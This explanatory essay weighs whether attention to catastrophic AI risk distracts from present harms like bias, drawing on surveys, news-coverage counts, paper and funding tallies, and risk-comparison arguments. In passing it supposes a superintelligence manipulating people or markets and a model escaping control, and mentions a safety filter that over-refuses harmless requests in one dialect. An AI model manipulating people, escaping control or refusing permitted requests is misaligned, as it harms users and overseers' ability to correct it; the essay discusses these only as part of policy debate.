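Critics often say that work on catastrophic risk distracts from the harms AI already causes. Surveys provide little evidence that it makes the public worry less about those harms. However, some official bodies have dropped bias from their work, and nobody has the figures to show whether catastrophic-risk work takes funding away from work on present harms.

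### The distraction argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Concern about catastrophe takes some of both away from present harms.
3. Present harms have the better claim to them.

If all three are true, regulators, researchers and funders should give catastrophe less of their time.

The argument became prominent in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, replied in Scientific American that AI was already causing real harm, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, which deserved more attention than "end-of-humanity hype". They also thought talk of extinction suited technology companies, because it concerns imagined systems rather than the products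 they sell.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how concern about extinction might divert attention from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people copy one another in choosing what to worry about. Rules written with superintelligence in mind could also do damage. For example, limits on releasing open models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction a global priority, but not to research on it. They expect plenty of warning, because AI would depend on people until machines ran everything from mines to chip factories.

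Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also puts present risks first because resources are limited, but supports continued research on models that pursue the wrong goals. Its case for waiting relied heavily on the view, now outdated, that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research.

In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future risks could in theory be mutually useful. They object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives, because no present harm can outweigh the result. On their account, this reasoning creates the conflict between the two concerns.

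### What the public worries about

Limited attention doesn't by itself make present harms and catastrophic risks compete. People who worry about an AI catastrophe might worry less about something unrelated, or an alarming story could make readers more suspicious of AI in general.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years,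 and how much they would matter.

The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
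| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest study. Participants in the third study also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

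Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten, though, while a legislature has to divide limited time between bills. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction occurs in funding and regulation.

Catastrophic risks have not dominated news coverage of AI either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, and economic risks in about 25%. These shares are uncertain because the model's categories often differed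 from those chosen by human coders, and the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it wanted. The counts also don't show which articles ministers read.

### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the distraction argument step by step and found it largely unsupported. They rely partly on five strands of evidence that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected in 2023:

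- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risk. Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month leaned the other way, with three of its four roundtables on risk covering subjects related to catastrophe.
- **Searches.** Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after extinction became news that spring. A statistical model found that interest in extinction mostly had no clear effect on interest in other AI topics, though it seemed to reduce searches about copyright.
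- **Followers.** Prominent critics of present-day AI gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, more than in any earlier grant. Ten American philanthropies then promised over $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change has not obviously led countries to neglect air pollution, which kills people now.

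All five pieces of evidence are weak, as Grunewald acknowledged. The release of ChatGPT could have raised interest in every AI topic at once, and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. The search model assumes that most hidden causes of this kind are absent. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so awards made in August may reflect decisions from before the spring. The comparison with air pollution has the same problem as the search data, since nobody knows how much cleaner the air would be if people had never campaigned about climate change. The evidence does count against a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, which some statements made in 2023 might have led people to expect.

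A later case in California runs against the argument. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, arguing in part that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. He signed a narrower bill on catastrophic risk the following year.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, but that may do little about a model that escapes control.

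### Papers and money

Research on catastrophic risk is mostly called AI safety, and research on bias and other social harms is mostly called AI ethics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, while their share stayed at about 5% to 7%.

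Ethics research therefore lost its lead without shrinking. Most of the growth in safety research was at general machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, close to its average of about 4.1% over the whole period. Safety seems to have gained its share from other subjects. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety hadn't grown, particularly if new students chose safety instead.

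Silva's stronger complaint is that safety researchers rarely mention harm to people or social groups. Only 11% of safety abstracts did, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and 8 of 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race. The study's definitions usually put research on social bias under ethics, which explains part of the gap. But few safety papers focused on catastrophe either. Just 28 dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% were about interpretability (how models work inside), red teaming or alignment training. Much of this work can also help reduce present harms, including jailbreaks.

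Funding has grown faster than publications. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose grants total roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, some money is counted twice, and the largest item, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is allocated to catastrophic risks in general. No comparable total exists for work on present harms, which banks, platforms and police forces also fund as part of their ordinary business.

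Even a reliable comparison would not show diversion. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and a dollar it moves to AI safety might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. What matters is the share d of new safety money that would have gone to present harms:

loss to present harms = d × increase in safety funding

The increase of about $1.3 billion expected in 2026 would cost work on present harms about $64 million if d were 5%, and nothing if d were zero. Nobody has estimated d, but researchers could do so by tracking what individual donors cut when they began to fund safety.

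Small losses could matter because some research on present harms is expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It also says that past grants went mainly to technical safety. At those prices, a funder that wants many papers for its money has a reason to avoid the studies that could show whether a biased recommendation changes a recruiter's decision.

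### Two fields that rarely write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. They sorted papers by keywords and authors by their papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% if labels were assigned at random on the same network.

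The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a few people, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network. Co-authorship data also miss researchers who read and use one another's work. The study shows that the fields are separate, not that they compete, though separation makes it easier for researchers in each field to see the other as a rival.

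### Official bodies that dropped bias

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left out these present harms to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

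This division of labour is reasonable if officials read both. A critic could answer that busy ministers may read only one and infer from its title what counts as safety. Résumé audits also show that bias persists in the newest models, so a focus on frontier AI is a poor reason to leave it out. Roytburg and Miller had already cited the 2025 edition in accusing international safety reports of largely neglecting bias. Their criticism was harsh, since that edition did address bias, but it fits the next edition.

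The new edition still covers scams, sexual deepfakes and effects on jobs. Britain made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Both cases kept present harms that involve crime alongside catastrophic risk but dropped bias as a focus. Concern about catastrophe may not be the main reason, because bias had become politically contentious by then. Still, people who work on bias have better grounds for the distraction argument than people who work on fraud or jailbreaks.

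### The argument from severity

Some researchers consider catastrophic risks more pressing than present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone in 2023 that AI replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The physicist Max Tegmark has said that once humanity is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

The usual way to compare such risks is to multiply the probability p of an event by the loss L it would cause:

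expected loss = p × L

A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths. Irreversibility strengthens the case for attention to catastrophic risks. A hospital can correct a biased algorithm, but Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinitely bad hell outweighs everything else. The comparison applies to arguments that count endless future generations, but not to the calculation above, which counts only people now alive and uses a probability that some experts consider too low. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

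Loi and colleagues object that such figures are opinions about something unprecedented, unlike the measured frequency of coin flips. This objection is serious because the expected number of deaths depends almost entirely on the probability chosen. If it is one in a million, expected deaths fall from 80 million to 8,000. But low confidence in a probability is no reason to set it at zero, and the same uncertainty undermines any confident claim that catastrophic risks can be addressed later. Richards and colleagues count on warning signs, but Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence might manipulate people or markets to get what it needed, so the signs could come too late.

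Severity alone also can't tell a funder where to spend. A funder needs to know how far its money would reduce the probability:

benefit = reduction in p × L

Nobody can measure that reduction for extinction, but researchers can measure the benefit directly for some present harms. For example, they found that a new prediction target removed most of the hospital algorithm's bias. This is a reason to spend at least some money on present harms, especially those that have received little so far, even for someone who considers extinction far worse.

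Other replies dispute the method. Loi and colleagues argue that basic rights can't be traded against benefits elsewhere, so a government can't excuse wrongful arrests by pointing to its work on superintelligence. They also suggest that rights violations could weaken democracies until they can't cooperate against larger threats, which resembles the accumulative account of catastrophe. Silva argues that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is judging, and that racism has already been catastrophic for Black people. That is a good reason to add up all the harms to a group before calling them minor, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

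Much of the disagreement about whether catastrophic risks distract from present harms is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. Concern about catastrophe will seem plainly a distraction to someone who puts the chance at one in a million, but not to someone who puts it at 5%.

### Proposals for joint work

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose managing both with the methods companies use for ordinary risks. An organisation places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it (for example through insurance) or stop the activity causing it. A chemical company, for example, already plans for both near-term spills and the long-term decline of its carbon-heavy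 business. Sætra and Danaher's tentative grid rates runaway AI as unlikely but extremely damaging, and discrimination as very likely but less damaging.

The grid would make disagreements easier to see, but people would still have to agree on where each risk goes. Sætra and Danaher also doubt that some critics would take part. Bender has said that people focused on extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and others consider the idea of an objective risk score political.

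In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less demanding approach, an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Such policies could include audits of algorithms and limits on military AI. An audit law could let one inspector test a model for racial bias and another test whether it helps with weapons, without either having to accept the other's view of the future. This seems the most practical of the proposals, though it covers only policies that both sides already want.

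Roytburg and Miller suggest that researchers create joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, and benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Such a benchmark would expose a filter that stops attackers by refusing too many harmless requests in a particular dialect.

A few institutions have already combined the two aims. Most leading developers' safety frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but set no threshold for discrimination. Silva identifies two exceptions: Nvidia's framework requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and that of the Canadian developer Cohere covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

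Among laws and government orders, Biden's order most explicitly addressed present harms and catastrophic risks together, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which has lasted longer, also covers both. It sets duties on recruitment software and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons. The duties on powerful models began to apply in August 2025, while those on recruitment software were postponed. The delay is poor evidence that catastrophic risks distracted lawmakers from present harms, because missing technical standards partly explain it.
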